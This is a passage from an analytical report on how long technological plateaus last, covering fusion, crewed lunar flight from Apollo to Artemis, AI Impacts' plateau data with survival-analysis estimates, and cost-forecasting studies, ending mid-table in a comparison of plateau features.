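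The approach has some experimental support. Alcator C-Mod, a small MIT tokamak with a strong conventional magnet, set a record for plasma pressure on its last day of operation in September 2016. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) describes it as the starting point for SPARC. That post and *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) are both on the company's own blog, but SPARC is also a conventional tokamak apart from its magnets, so its designers can draw on decades of data. The company has convinced investors, raising $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in July 2026, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

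Other companies are much further behind on the physics:

- General Fusion of Canada announced in October 2026 that it had heated plasma past 1 keV, MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports. A Princeton tokamak reached 1.5 keV in 1976.
- Fuse, in California, produced 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot, which it calls a record for a fusion company, as Proctor (2026) reports in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*. NIF's best shot produced about 2.4 million times as many.
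- Pacific Fusion plans to crush fuel with huge pulses of electric current. It broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, which has agreed to collaborate.
- Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, the earliest date any company has contracted for.

Small machines can be rebuilt quickly. FuZE, now run by Zap Energy, raised its triple product more than fivefold between 2018 and 2022, doubling it every 1.6 years. But tokamaks improved at nearly the same pace when they were small, and FuZE's 2022 result only matches the French tokamak TFR's from 1974. It is unknown whether FuZE's successors can keep that pace once they become large and expensive.

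SPARC is the better test of whether the cycle of building and testing has become shorter. Its builder was founded in 2018, so a start in 2027 would mean nine years from founding to first operation. TFTR took a little under seven years from approval to first plasma, and JET took ten from the start of design work. New magnets and private money have made the wait much shorter than ITER's half-century, but only about as short as it was for government projects before the plateau.

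If SPARC reaches a gain of 1 in 2027, tokamaks will have gone thirty years without a new record for gain. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, in the early 2030s. The company published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in June 2026, according to Proctor's *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (2026). SPARC will not make its own tritium or run for months at a time, so ARC would have to do both for the first time while trying to sell electricity.

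## Crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit

The US government cut the budget of Apollo, its programme to land people on the Moon, while the programme was succeeding, whereas governments cut fusion budgets before any machine had produced useful power. After Apollo ended, astronauts went no farther than low Earth orbit for more than half a century. That orbit is within about 2,000 km of the ground, while the Moon is about 385,000 km away.

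### The plateau and the plans of 1969

Between December 1968 and December 1972, NASA sent nine crews of three to the Moon. Six crews landed, two only orbited, and Apollo 13 had to turn back after an explosion. Three men went twice, so 24 people made the trip. Nobody followed them until April 2026, when four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II.

The plateau counts as lasting by either measure of when it ends. If any crewed flight ends it, it lasted 53 years. If the yearly number of travellers has to pass the record of nine, set in 1969, the plateau continues, because only four people went in 2026.

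Hardly anyone expected this in 1969. The airline Pan Am put more than 90,000 people on a waiting list for flights to the Moon. NASA's *55 Years Ago*, an official history, gives the dates in the agency's internal plans from that summer.

| Plan in mid-1969 | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12-person space station | 1975 | Skylab housed crews of three in 1973–74, and the International Space Station has had residents since 2000 |
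| Space shuttle | 1977 | First flight in 1981 |
| Moon base | 1976 | Nobody has built one |
| Crewed flight to Mars | As early as the 1980s | Nobody has gone |

*The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), a report to President Nixon by the Space Task Group, which his vice president chaired, concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. It offered him three options. The most ambitious would have more than doubled NASA's budget by 1980, and the middle one put a Mars mission in about 1986. Nixon thought all three were too expensive and eventually approved only the shuttle, in January 1972.

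### Why going further costs so much

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards, and early in a trip it also has to push the propellant it will burn later. The rocket equation gives the starting mass it needs:

m₀ = m₁ × e^(Δv/vₑ)

Here m₁ is the mass left after the engine has fired, Δv is the change in speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Each burn multiplies the mass that the earlier burns have to move.

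A ship for three astronauts that weighs 12 tonnes without propellant has to slow down by only about 0.1 km/s to return from low Earth orbit. If its exhaust speed is 3.05 km/s, its mass in orbit, including propellant, has to be 12 × e^(0.1/3.05), or 12.4 tonnes.

For a Moon landing, we assume the ship also brings a lander with a 2.2-tonne cabin and a 2.1-tonne lower half that stays on the surface. A 13-tonne rocket stage, burning hydrogen with an exhaust speed of 4.13 km/s, pushes everything out of Earth orbit. These figures are close to Apollo's. We calculate backwards from the end of the trip, because each burn has to move the propellant for the later ones.

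| Burn, last to first | Mass after burn | Change in speed | Mass before burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship leaves lunar orbit for home | 12.0 t | 1.0 km/s | 16.7 t |
| Cabin lifts off from the Moon | 2.2 t | 1.9 km/s | 4.1 t |
| Lander descends (cabin plus lower half) | 6.2 t | 2.1 km/s | 12.3 t |
| Ship and lander enter lunar orbit | 29.0 t | 0.9 km/s | 39.0 t |
| Everything leaves Earth orbit (adds the 13 t stage) | 52.0 t | 3.1 km/s | 110 t |

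The landing needs about nine times as much mass in low Earth orbit as the orbital mission. Apollo 11, which carried reserves and equipment that this example omits, had a mass of about 135 tonnes in low Earth orbit. Using a separate lander kept the total down, because taking the whole 12-tonne ship to the surface and back would require at least 215 tonnes by the same method.

Mars is harder still. A mission design NASA published in 2009 needed about 850 tonnes in Earth orbit, roughly twice the mass of the International Space Station, even with nuclear engines. The rocket equation makes these trips expensive, but it applied equally in 1969, when crews were flying to the Moon.

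### Why the flights stopped

NASA's spending peaked in 1966. The table gives it in current dollars and adjusted for consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Spending | In 1966 dollars | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.8% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | $3.8 billion | 2.3% |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5% |
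| 1975 | $3.3 billion | $2.0 billion | 1.0% |
| 2024 | $25 billion | $2.6 billion | 0.4% |

NASA's spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by two-thirds between 1966 and 1975, and more than half of that fall came before Apollo 11 landed. Some of the fall was natural, since NASA had finished building its launch sites and designing its rockets. But the Vietnam War and domestic programmes were also competing for the money, and President Johnson showed little interest in paying for anything after the first landings. By the time the Space Task Group reported, the number of people working for NASA and its contractors had dropped from 420,000 to about 190,000.

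The goal had also been narrow. President Kennedy asked for a landing before the end of the decade because the Soviet Union kept beating the United States to milestones in space. The panel told Nixon that this race "has been won", at least for the short term, and that public frustration over Soviet successes had gone. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972, so no Soviet landing revived public frustration.

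Many Americans thought the money should go elsewhere. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led demonstrators to Cape Canaveral on the eve of the Apollo 11 launch and confronted the head of NASA.

One government paid for all the flights, so nobody else could continue them once it stopped. NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 and two more landings that September, and Nixon considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17. The political explanation fits this history better than a purely financial one. The United States was richer in 1975 than in 1966 and could have afforded more landings, but its leaders no longer had a reason to pay for them.

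Robotic probes were a partial substitute for crewed flight. Scientists complained to the panel about its cost, and the panel wanted to make more use of automated spacecraft. Two American probes landed on Mars in 1976, ten years before the middle option would have sent people. But robots were a poor replacement on the Moon, where three Soviet probes collected about 0.3 kg of rock and soil between 1970 and 1976, compared with the 382 kg Apollo brought back.

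Robotic exploration also shrank as Apollo ended, whereas it should have grown if robots had displaced astronauts. *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020), an essay on space planning in the 1980s, notes that the United States sent no probe to Halley's Comet in 1985–86, when other countries sent several. Robots probably did more to weaken the scientific case for returning to the Moon than to end Apollo.

### The Shuttle and the cancelled restarts

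The Space Shuttle was supposed to make everything else affordable. In the early 1970s NASA planned almost 50 flights a year at about $10.5 million each, or roughly $57 million in 2010 dollars. The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years and never more than nine times in one year. During its operating years each flight cost about $1.2 billion in 2010 dollars, around twenty times what NASA had planned.

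The Shuttle was only partly reusable, since it discarded its large outer fuel tank on each flight. Between flights, technicians had to overhaul the engines and inspect more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles. NASA had to pay this workforce however often the Shuttle flew, so a low flight rate made each flight more expensive. The Shuttle also could not leave low Earth orbit.

The Shuttle's failure helps explain why Moon flights took so long to resume, but not why they stopped, because it first flew more than eight years after Apollo 17. It used up most of the money for crewed flight without making a Moon mission any cheaper. In 1986 a presidential commission found that NASA's budget for research and technology, adjusted for inflation, was about 10% of its Apollo peak. The commission warned in its report, which the National Space Society has put online, that NASA was "still living on the investments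 made then".

Presidents tried twice to restart the programme before Artemis:

- In 1989 George H. W. Bush proposed a Moon base followed by a landing on Mars. Estimates of the cost reached about $500 billion over two to three decades. Congress provided almost nothing, and the Clinton administration dropped the plan.
- In 2004 George W. Bush set a goal of returning to the Moon by 2020, in a programme that became known as Constellation. An independent panel found in 2009 that it needed about $3 billion a year more than it was getting. President Obama cancelled it in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion.

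Congress then ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), largely from Shuttle parts and with the Shuttle's contractors. NASA also kept Orion, Constellation's crew capsule. In 2017 President Trump made the Moon NASA's goal again, and his first administration later set up the Artemis program, which included SLS and Orion.

Artemis has also had cancellations. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA's inspector general found large cost increases and delays in equipment the agency has since abandoned. One item, an adapter for joining rocket stages, was on course to cost nearly half a billion dollars.

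### What NASA lost with the Saturn V

The Saturn V rocket launched all nine Moon crews. NASA's administrator, James Webb, ordered 15 of them, then shut down the assembly line in 1968, a year before the first landing. Thirteen flew, and the other two became museum exhibits.

NASA kept the plans for its Saturn rockets on microfilm at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, contrary to a popular story that it lost or destroyed them. A federal archive in Georgia also holds about 80 cubic metres of Saturn documents.

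The plans alone are not enough to build another Saturn V. Thousands of companies had supplied the parts, and many have closed or stopped making them. The factories scrapped or reused their special tools, and NASA rebuilt the launch pads for the Shuttle. Much of the knowledge was never written down. When young engineers at Marshall took apart a stored F-1, the Saturn V's main engine, for tests in 2013, they found that welders had adjusted each engine by hand in ways the drawings did not show. They scanned the parts to make new digital models, then fired one section of the engine successfully.

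So engineers could recover the knowledge, but only by redoing much of the work. Modern materials and electronics would have made a redesign sensible anyway. The SLS was announced in 2011 and did not fly until 2022, even though it used engines left over from the Shuttle.

Losing the Saturn V made a restart slower and more expensive, but it probably did not prolong the plateau much by itself. Two complete rockets sat unused in the 1970s, and Congress rejected the 1989 plan before anyone had tried to build the hardware.

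### Artemis in December 2026

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned on 10 April. It carried three Americans and a Canadian and came within 4,067 miles (6,545 km) of the Moon's surface, according to NASA (2026). The crew reached 406,771 km from Earth, less than 2% beyond Apollo 13's record. OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) reports that they neither landed on the Moon nor orbited it. Apollo 8 had already orbited the Moon in 1968.

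| Mission | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis I | November–December 2022 | Uncrewed flight around the Moon |
| Artemis II | April 2026 | Crewed flight around the Moon |
| Artemis III | Planned for mid-2027 | Docking practice with lunar landers in low Earth orbit |
| Artemis IV | Planned for 2028 | Crewed landing near the lunar south pole |

Artemis III was originally going to land on the Moon, but NASA changed its purpose in February 2026, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Its crew will try docking with test versions of two landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. NASA says astronauts may enter Blue Moon but will not enter Starship. The agency expects to choose between the landers about a year before Artemis IV, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch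 thwarted* (2026).

*NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the landing date depends mainly on the landers and new spacesuits. When NASA hired SpaceX in 2021, it was aiming to land in 2024. Five years later, the landing is still about two years away. Scientific American reports that NASA also wants a $30 billion Moon base by 2036. That is sixty years later than the date in NASA's 1969 plan.

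### Cheaper rockets or renewed rivalry

Launching to low Earth orbit has become much cheaper. SpaceX recovers and reuses the first stage of its Falcon 9 and charges about $70 million to launch roughly 17 tonnes, or $4,000 per kilogram. Launching on a fully loaded Shuttle cost about $44,000 per kilogram. But Artemis II flew on the SLS, a rocket that flies only once. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost about $4.1 billion, including the Orion capsule.

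The timing also suggests that cheap launch did not cause the return. Congress ordered the SLS in 2010, mainly to protect jobs at the Shuttle's contractors, and SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster seven years later. Rivalry with China became a major argument later. In a speech reproduced in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman declared "a new space race" and warned that China could land astronauts within three years. He has a budget to defend, which gives him a reason to stress the rivalry, but China is building a rocket and lander and has set itself a deadline of 2030.

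Starship could change the economics, because SpaceX intends to reuse all of it. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, but SpaceX recovered neither stage (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). On the next flight, the booster exploded on 13 November when its engines stopped too early on the way down, but the launch tower's arms caught the upper stage the next day, after 22 hours in space (ABC News, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms*). SpaceX had caught three earlier boosters. It has not yet flown an upper stage twice, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, expects it to do so early in 2027.

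Even a fully reusable Starship has to refuel in orbit before going to the Moon. Suppose the empty ship weighs 100 tonnes and its exhaust speed is 3.7 km/s. The trip from Earth orbit to the lunar surface and back to lunar orbit requires a total speed change of 8.0 km/s, based on the table above. The rocket equation then gives a starting mass of about 870 tonnes, of which 770 tonnes is propellant. If each tanker delivers 100 tonnes, the ship needs eight tanker flights, before allowing for propellant that boils away. In 2023, a NASA official put the number in the high teens.

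SpaceX had not yet tried to transfer propellant between two ships by August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). The two flights since then had other aims. Each landing will be cheap only if tankers can fly often and at low cost, as NASA once expected the Shuttle to do.

The political motive for going to the Moon has returned, but the economics have not yet changed. Private demand is untested. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa booked a Starship flight around the Moon in 2018, expecting to go in 2023, but cancelled in 2024 because he could not tell when the rocket would be ready.

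The Saturn V had no customer except NASA, but SpaceX also needs Starship to launch its own internet satellites and the data centres it wants to put in orbit. If the government lost interest in the Moon again, SpaceX would still have a reason to keep the factory open, so a later president would not have to develop a new rocket. This would not protect the lander's crew cabin, the spacesuits or the Orion capsule.

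## How long plateaus last across technologies

These four technologies are known for their long stalls, so they can't show how often stalls last that long. Estimating that requires a larger set of stalls chosen without regard to length.

### Selection in both directions

Anyone looking for stalled technologies will mostly find long plateaus, because a fifty-year plateau is ten times as likely as a five-year one to be under way on any given date. People also remember long plateaus better. Few remember, for example, that the efficiency of steam power plants stopped improving for five years from 1933.

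The AI winters are biased the other way, toward recovery. People call a slump a winter because the field later recovered. Passenger airships vanished after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and nobody calls that an airship winter. If AI had never recovered from its slumps, hardly anyone would now be asking how long a scaling stall would last. The two recoveries are therefore weak evidence that recovery was likely.

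### AI Impacts' eighteen plateaus

*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, examines eleven series of performance data, some covering more than a century. It identifies 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. Heninger identified both by eye and did no statistical analysis.

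The table gives the year each plateau began and its length in years. A plus sign marks a plateau that was still running when the data ended.

| Measure | Plateaus |
|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940: 30+ |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1955: 10+ |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1933: 5; 1943: 5; 1960: 10+ |
| Crewed altitude record | 1935: 16; 1970: 53+ |
| Land speed record | 1909: 12; 1939: 24; 1970: 27 |
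| Tallest structure | 1963: 46 |
| Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 1988: 27 |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1935: 5; 1960: 20 |
| Light intensity | 1943: 17; 1976: 19 |
| Performance of fibre-optic cables | 1985: 5 |
| Longest bridge span | 1937: 45 |

These are all capability plateaus, like fusion's, but one of them, the plateau in altitude, overlaps with the plateau in crewed deep-space flight. It began with Apollo 13 in 1970 and lasted 56 years, until Artemis II ended it in April 2026.

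The 18 plateaus are not independent. Eight of them began between 1933 and 1943, and AI Impacts suggests that the Second World War redirected research. There is no similar cluster around 1970, when some economists think technology in general began to stagnate. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, a blog essay, also argues that there was no general slowdown in measured trends at that time. But the essay covers only what was easy to quantify, so it would miss a fall in the number of entirely new inventions.

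### The median length

From shortest to longest, the plateaus lasted 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 12, 16, 17, 19, 20, 24, 27, 27, 30, 45, 46 and 53 years. The median is 18 years, but this treats the four unfinished plateaus as if they had ended when the data ended.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as there are data on it. For each length at which a plateau ended, we calculate the fraction of the remaining plateaus that lasted longer. Multiplying these fractions up to a given length gives an estimate of the share of all plateaus that last longer than that.

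| Length in years | Plateaus with data to this length | Ended at this length | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 14/18 = 78% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 78% × 11/12 = 71% |
| 16 | 11 | 1 | 71% × 10/11 = 65% |
| 17 | 10 | 1 | 65% × 9/10 = 58% |
| 19 | 9 | 1 | 58% × 8/9 = 52% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 52% × 7/8 = 45% |
| 24 | 7 | 1 | 45% × 6/7 = 39% |

Locomotives and steam plants drop out at 10 years, so only 12 plateaus remain at 12 years. The share still going falls below half at 20 years, which is therefore the median length. About 39% of the plateaus lasted at least 25 years, the threshold for a lasting plateau. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 63%.

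Heninger's judgments by eye also affect the result, in three ways:

- Accelerator energy never stopped rising. It only slowed down, so its two entries should arguably not count.
- He left out three records that were still standing when his data ended or when he published. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai had been the tallest structure since 2009, Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge had had the longest span since 1998, and nobody had beaten the land speed record of 1997.
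- He ignored small improvements. A Polish radio mast passed the 1963 height record by about 3% in 1974, for example. If small improvements end a plateau, four of the long ones split into eight shorter ones.

| Change to the calculation | Median | Share lasting 25 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 39% |
| Leave out accelerators | 24 years | 44% |
| Add the three missing records | 24 years | 46% |
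| Let small improvements end a plateau | 16 years | 26% |

The choice of series probably makes plateaus look longer than they usually are. Eight of the eleven come from AI Impacts' earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, which are easiest to notice after a long flat period. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that search found several advances equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which used cases from the same search, objected that it leaves out technologies that developed without jumps, such as computers, guns and mobile phones.

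### Pauses shorter than five years

The list includes only plateaus of five years or more, because a shorter pause would not count as a plateau. The median of twenty years therefore applies only to stalls that have already lasted five years, and most pauses end before then.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, printers and car batteries. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale and counted every improvement, however small. The average wait between improvements ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs. It was under five years for 13 of the 25 technologies.

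Electronic components also improve in bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to follow 29 measures, such as memory clock speed. They looked for bursts, meaning years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%, and found that 78% of them lasted only one year. When they tried to forecast bursts for a wider set of 204 measures, adding twenty indicators of competition and the range of products on sale made the forecasts worse than using past improvements alone. A year or two without progress is therefore normal even in a technology that is still advancing, and market indicators are little help in predicting when the next improvement will come.

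### How four plateaus ended

The height plateau began in 1963 with a 629-metre television mast in North Dakota, a thin steel tower held upright by cables. It ended in 2009, when the Burj Khalifa reached its full height of 828 metres. Its engineers braced a central core with three wings, which let them build a usable skyscraper far taller than any before, and they had a developer willing to pay for a landmark.

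The record for light intensity stopped rising in 1943 and started again in 1960 with the laser. An ordinary lamp sends light in all directions, and no lens can make the focused spot brighter than the lamp itself. A laser produces a narrow beam that lenses can concentrate much further. By 1976 lasers had raised the record about ten-billion-fold, but the strongest pulses were by then damaging the equipment that amplified them. In 1985 physicists got around this by stretching each pulse in time, amplifying it and then compressing it. AI Impacts dates the end of the second plateau to 1995, ten years after that invention.

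John Cobb set a land speed record of 595 km/h in 1939. His car, like all its rivals, drove its wheels with piston engines, so its speed depended on how well the tyres gripped the ground. Cobb raised his record to 634 km/h in 1947, one of the small improvements that Heninger ignored. A jet engine pushes a car forward directly. Craig Breedlove's jet car reached 656 km/h in 1963, and by the end of 1965 he had passed 960 km/h.

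Deployment of battery-electric cars plateaued for almost a century. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, and about 34,000 were on American roads in 1912. Petrol cars then became much cheaper, and electric starters removed the need to crank their engines by hand. The number of electric cars in the world probably did not pass the 1912 American figure until about 2011. The plateau ended because of the lithium-ion battery, which stores several times as much energy per kilogram as the old lead-acid type.

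Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for portable electronics, so the solution came from an industry that was not trying to revive electric cars. Carmakers were slow to recognise the batteries' potential. Sood and colleagues recount that General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells and did not launch a lithium-ion car until December 2010, after Tesla had done so.

### When a basic design runs out

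Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* supplied the data on tractors, locomotives and steam plants, had a theory that fits several of these cases. He used the term "technological guidepost" for a basic design that engineers improve in many small steps without changing its essential features. In his theory, progress stops when they reach the best version the design allows, and resumes when someone introduces a new design. According to Sood and colleagues, Sahal thought designs reach their limits because they become too large or too complex.

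The jet car, the laser and the lithium-ion battery match this account, but other cases do not. The car that set the land speed record in 1997 was jet-powered, like Breedlove's. The Humber Bridge in England, which ended the long plateau in bridge spans in 1981, was a suspension bridge like the Golden Gate. Artemis II broke the altitude record with the same basic design as Apollo 13, a capsule on a single-use rocket, once the US government had paid for another flight. Falling demand can also start a plateau before a design reaches its limits. AI Impacts points out that cheaper fuel gives manufacturers less reason to make tractors efficient.

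Sahal's theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any record-breaking machine has something new about it. It does not predict how long people will take to find the next design.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, built a mathematical model around a similar distinction and tested it on 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from finding superconductors to Formula 1 racing. In their model, each attempt either starts from scratch or tries to improve one part of the best existing solution. If nobody has improved that part in the last Q attempts, the chance that the record survives w more is roughly:

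Q/(Q + w)

If all the attempts are equally good on average, the best of Q + w attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it is among the first Q is Q/(Q + w). So after 100 failures, there is an even chance that the next 100 will fail too. The formula holds while w is small compared with the total number of attempts ever made. Beyond that point, completely new designs become more likely to break the record.

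In all nine fields Yin and Wang studied, the longer a record had stood, the longer it was likely to remain unbeaten. But they measured time in attempts rather than years, and 5.8 million of those attempts came from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Stalled technologies often attract few attempts, as tokamaks did after 1997, so the years since a record can overstate how many attempts to beat it have failed.

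### Why studies of costs find steadier progress

Economists and physicists who study costs have found long-term trends much more reliable than Heninger's list suggests. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means making forecasts using only the data available at a past date and checking them against what happened later.

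Two simple laws gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, the learning rate is constant, so cost depends on total production instead of time. Wright's law was slightly more accurate. Errors grew with time, but slowly enough for the forecasts to be useful. One forecast, based on data up to 2009, was that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12.

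Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is:

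K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate, and τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the trend. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each from six years of data and up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

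This method gives a low probability of a long stall. Solar module prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Prices fell by more than four-fifths between 2013 and 2024.

But the technologies most likely to stall rarely enter these datasets. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. Concorde was not in production for that long, and fusion has no product to price. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. Nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen by about 14% a year, was one of the 13. The 5% figure for solar therefore depends on the assumption that solar belongs with the technologies that kept getting cheaper.

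Many of the series also cover only 15 or 20 years. Heninger's periods of progress averaged 20 years, so a series could easily fall within one such period. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals, and much of that data came from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the industry's costs.

Production grew almost exponentially for nearly every technology that Nagy and colleagues studied, which makes it hard to tell why costs fell. Sahal had shown that when production grows exponentially, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecasts. If cost is proportional to e^(−at), as in Moore's law, and total production is proportional to e^(gt), then cost is also proportional to production^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecast badly, the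 other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The laws disagree only when production stops growing exponentially. Moore's law implies that costs would keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's implies that they would fall more slowly. Nagy and colleagues had no examples to test this on, so their evidence of steady progress comes almost entirely from technologies whose makers were producing more every year.

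## Testing which features make a plateau last

Studies of cost trends reveal little about what makes a stall last. Another approach is to compare plateaus that have lasted with plateaus that ended, and look for features that only one group shares. Progress has not resumed on any large scale in supersonic passenger flight, nuclear fission, fusion or crewed deep-space flight. It has resumed in building height, light intensity, land speed and battery-electric cars.

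### Eight yes-or-no questions

Loose explanations fit almost anything. "It was too expensive", for example, applies to nearly every technology that people have abandoned. These questions are narrower, and a yes to any of them should make a long plateau more likely:

1. Steep cost: did each further gain in performance cost more than the one before?
2. Substitute: could most customers meet the same need another way for the same money or less?
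3. One buyer: did a single customer or government pay for nearly all the work?
4. Slow iteration: were the units so large that a new design took five years or more from approval to first use?
5. Site building: did builders put together most of each unit where it would stand, adapting the design to the place?
6. Strict rules: did harm to people other than the customers lead governments to restrict the technology?
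7. Lost skills: did production stop for so long that the teams and factories dispersed?
8. Isolation: was no other industry working on the parts that limited performance?

The answers should describe the technology at about the time its plateau began, because hindsight makes some questions too easy to answer. The answer about lost skills is the exception, because skills take years to disappear.

### The scores

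Some of these technologies plateaued more than once. The table uses the plateaus that began in 1963 for structure height (46 years), 1976 for light intensity (19 years) and 1939 for land speed (24 years). For electric cars, it covers about 1912 to 2011. An asterisk marks a disputed score.

| Feature | Supersonic flight | Fission | Fusion | Deep space | Height | Light | Land speed | Electric cars |
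|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep cost | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes* | No | No* | Yes |
| One buyer | No* | No | No* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Slow iteration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No* | No | No |
| Site building | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strict rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes* | No | No | No |
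| Lost skills | Yes | Yes* | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Isolation | Yes* | Yes | No* | No* | No | No | No | No |

The reasons for the disputed scores are:

- Steep cost: two reactors produce about twice as much power as one for about twice the price. Fission became more expensive over time, but not because each extra gigawatt was harder to produce.
- Substitute: robots could do only part of what astronauts did on the Moon. A developer who needs floor space can build two shorter towers, though not one who wants a landmark. Aircraft were already faster than cars in 1939, but they could not win a land speed record.
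- One buyer: two governments paid to develop Concorde, but 16 airlines took options on it. The United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union each had a fusion programme.
- Slow iteration: the Burj Khalifa took six years to build, although workers put up the television mast that set the 1963 record in about a month. The biggest lasers filled whole buildings, but physicists could rebuild ordinary ones in months.
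- Strict rules: many cities limit building heights because of shadows and traffic, as Ahlfeldt and Barr (2020), in *The Economics of Skyscrapers*, describe. A developer can often avoid these limits by choosing another city.
- Lost skills: China and South Korea kept building reactors while American and European teams broke up. Most makers of electric cars had closed or switched to petrol by the 1930s, but Britain's electric milk floats kept some of the skills alive.
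- Isolation: air forces went on improving supersonic engines, but mainly for short bursts of speed. Hospital scanners and particle accelerators needed superconducting magnets, as fusion did, and satellite owners needed better rockets.

A score for steep cost needs evidence too, even when it is not disputed. For tall office buildings, Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate that adding 10% to the height raises the construction cost per square metre by about 2.5%. The figure is 5.6% for tall apartment buildings and can exceed 10% for the very tallest buildings. In his Nobel lecture, *Extreme Light Physics and Application*, Mourou (2018) explains that before 1985 a stronger laser pulse required a wider beam. This required a large, expensive laser that could fire only infrequently, so a few big facilities did most high-intensity research.

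### Which features separate the groups

The plateaus in structure height and electric cars lasted well over 25 years but then ended decisively, so the next table treats "lasted a long time" and "has not resumed at scale" as separate outcomes. For each outcome, it shows how many of the eight cases each feature classifies correctly if a "yes" is taken to predict the worse result.

| Feature | Present where progress has not resumed | Present where it has | Correct on resumption | Correct on lasting 25 years |
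|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep cost | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Substitute | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| One buyer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Slow iteration | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
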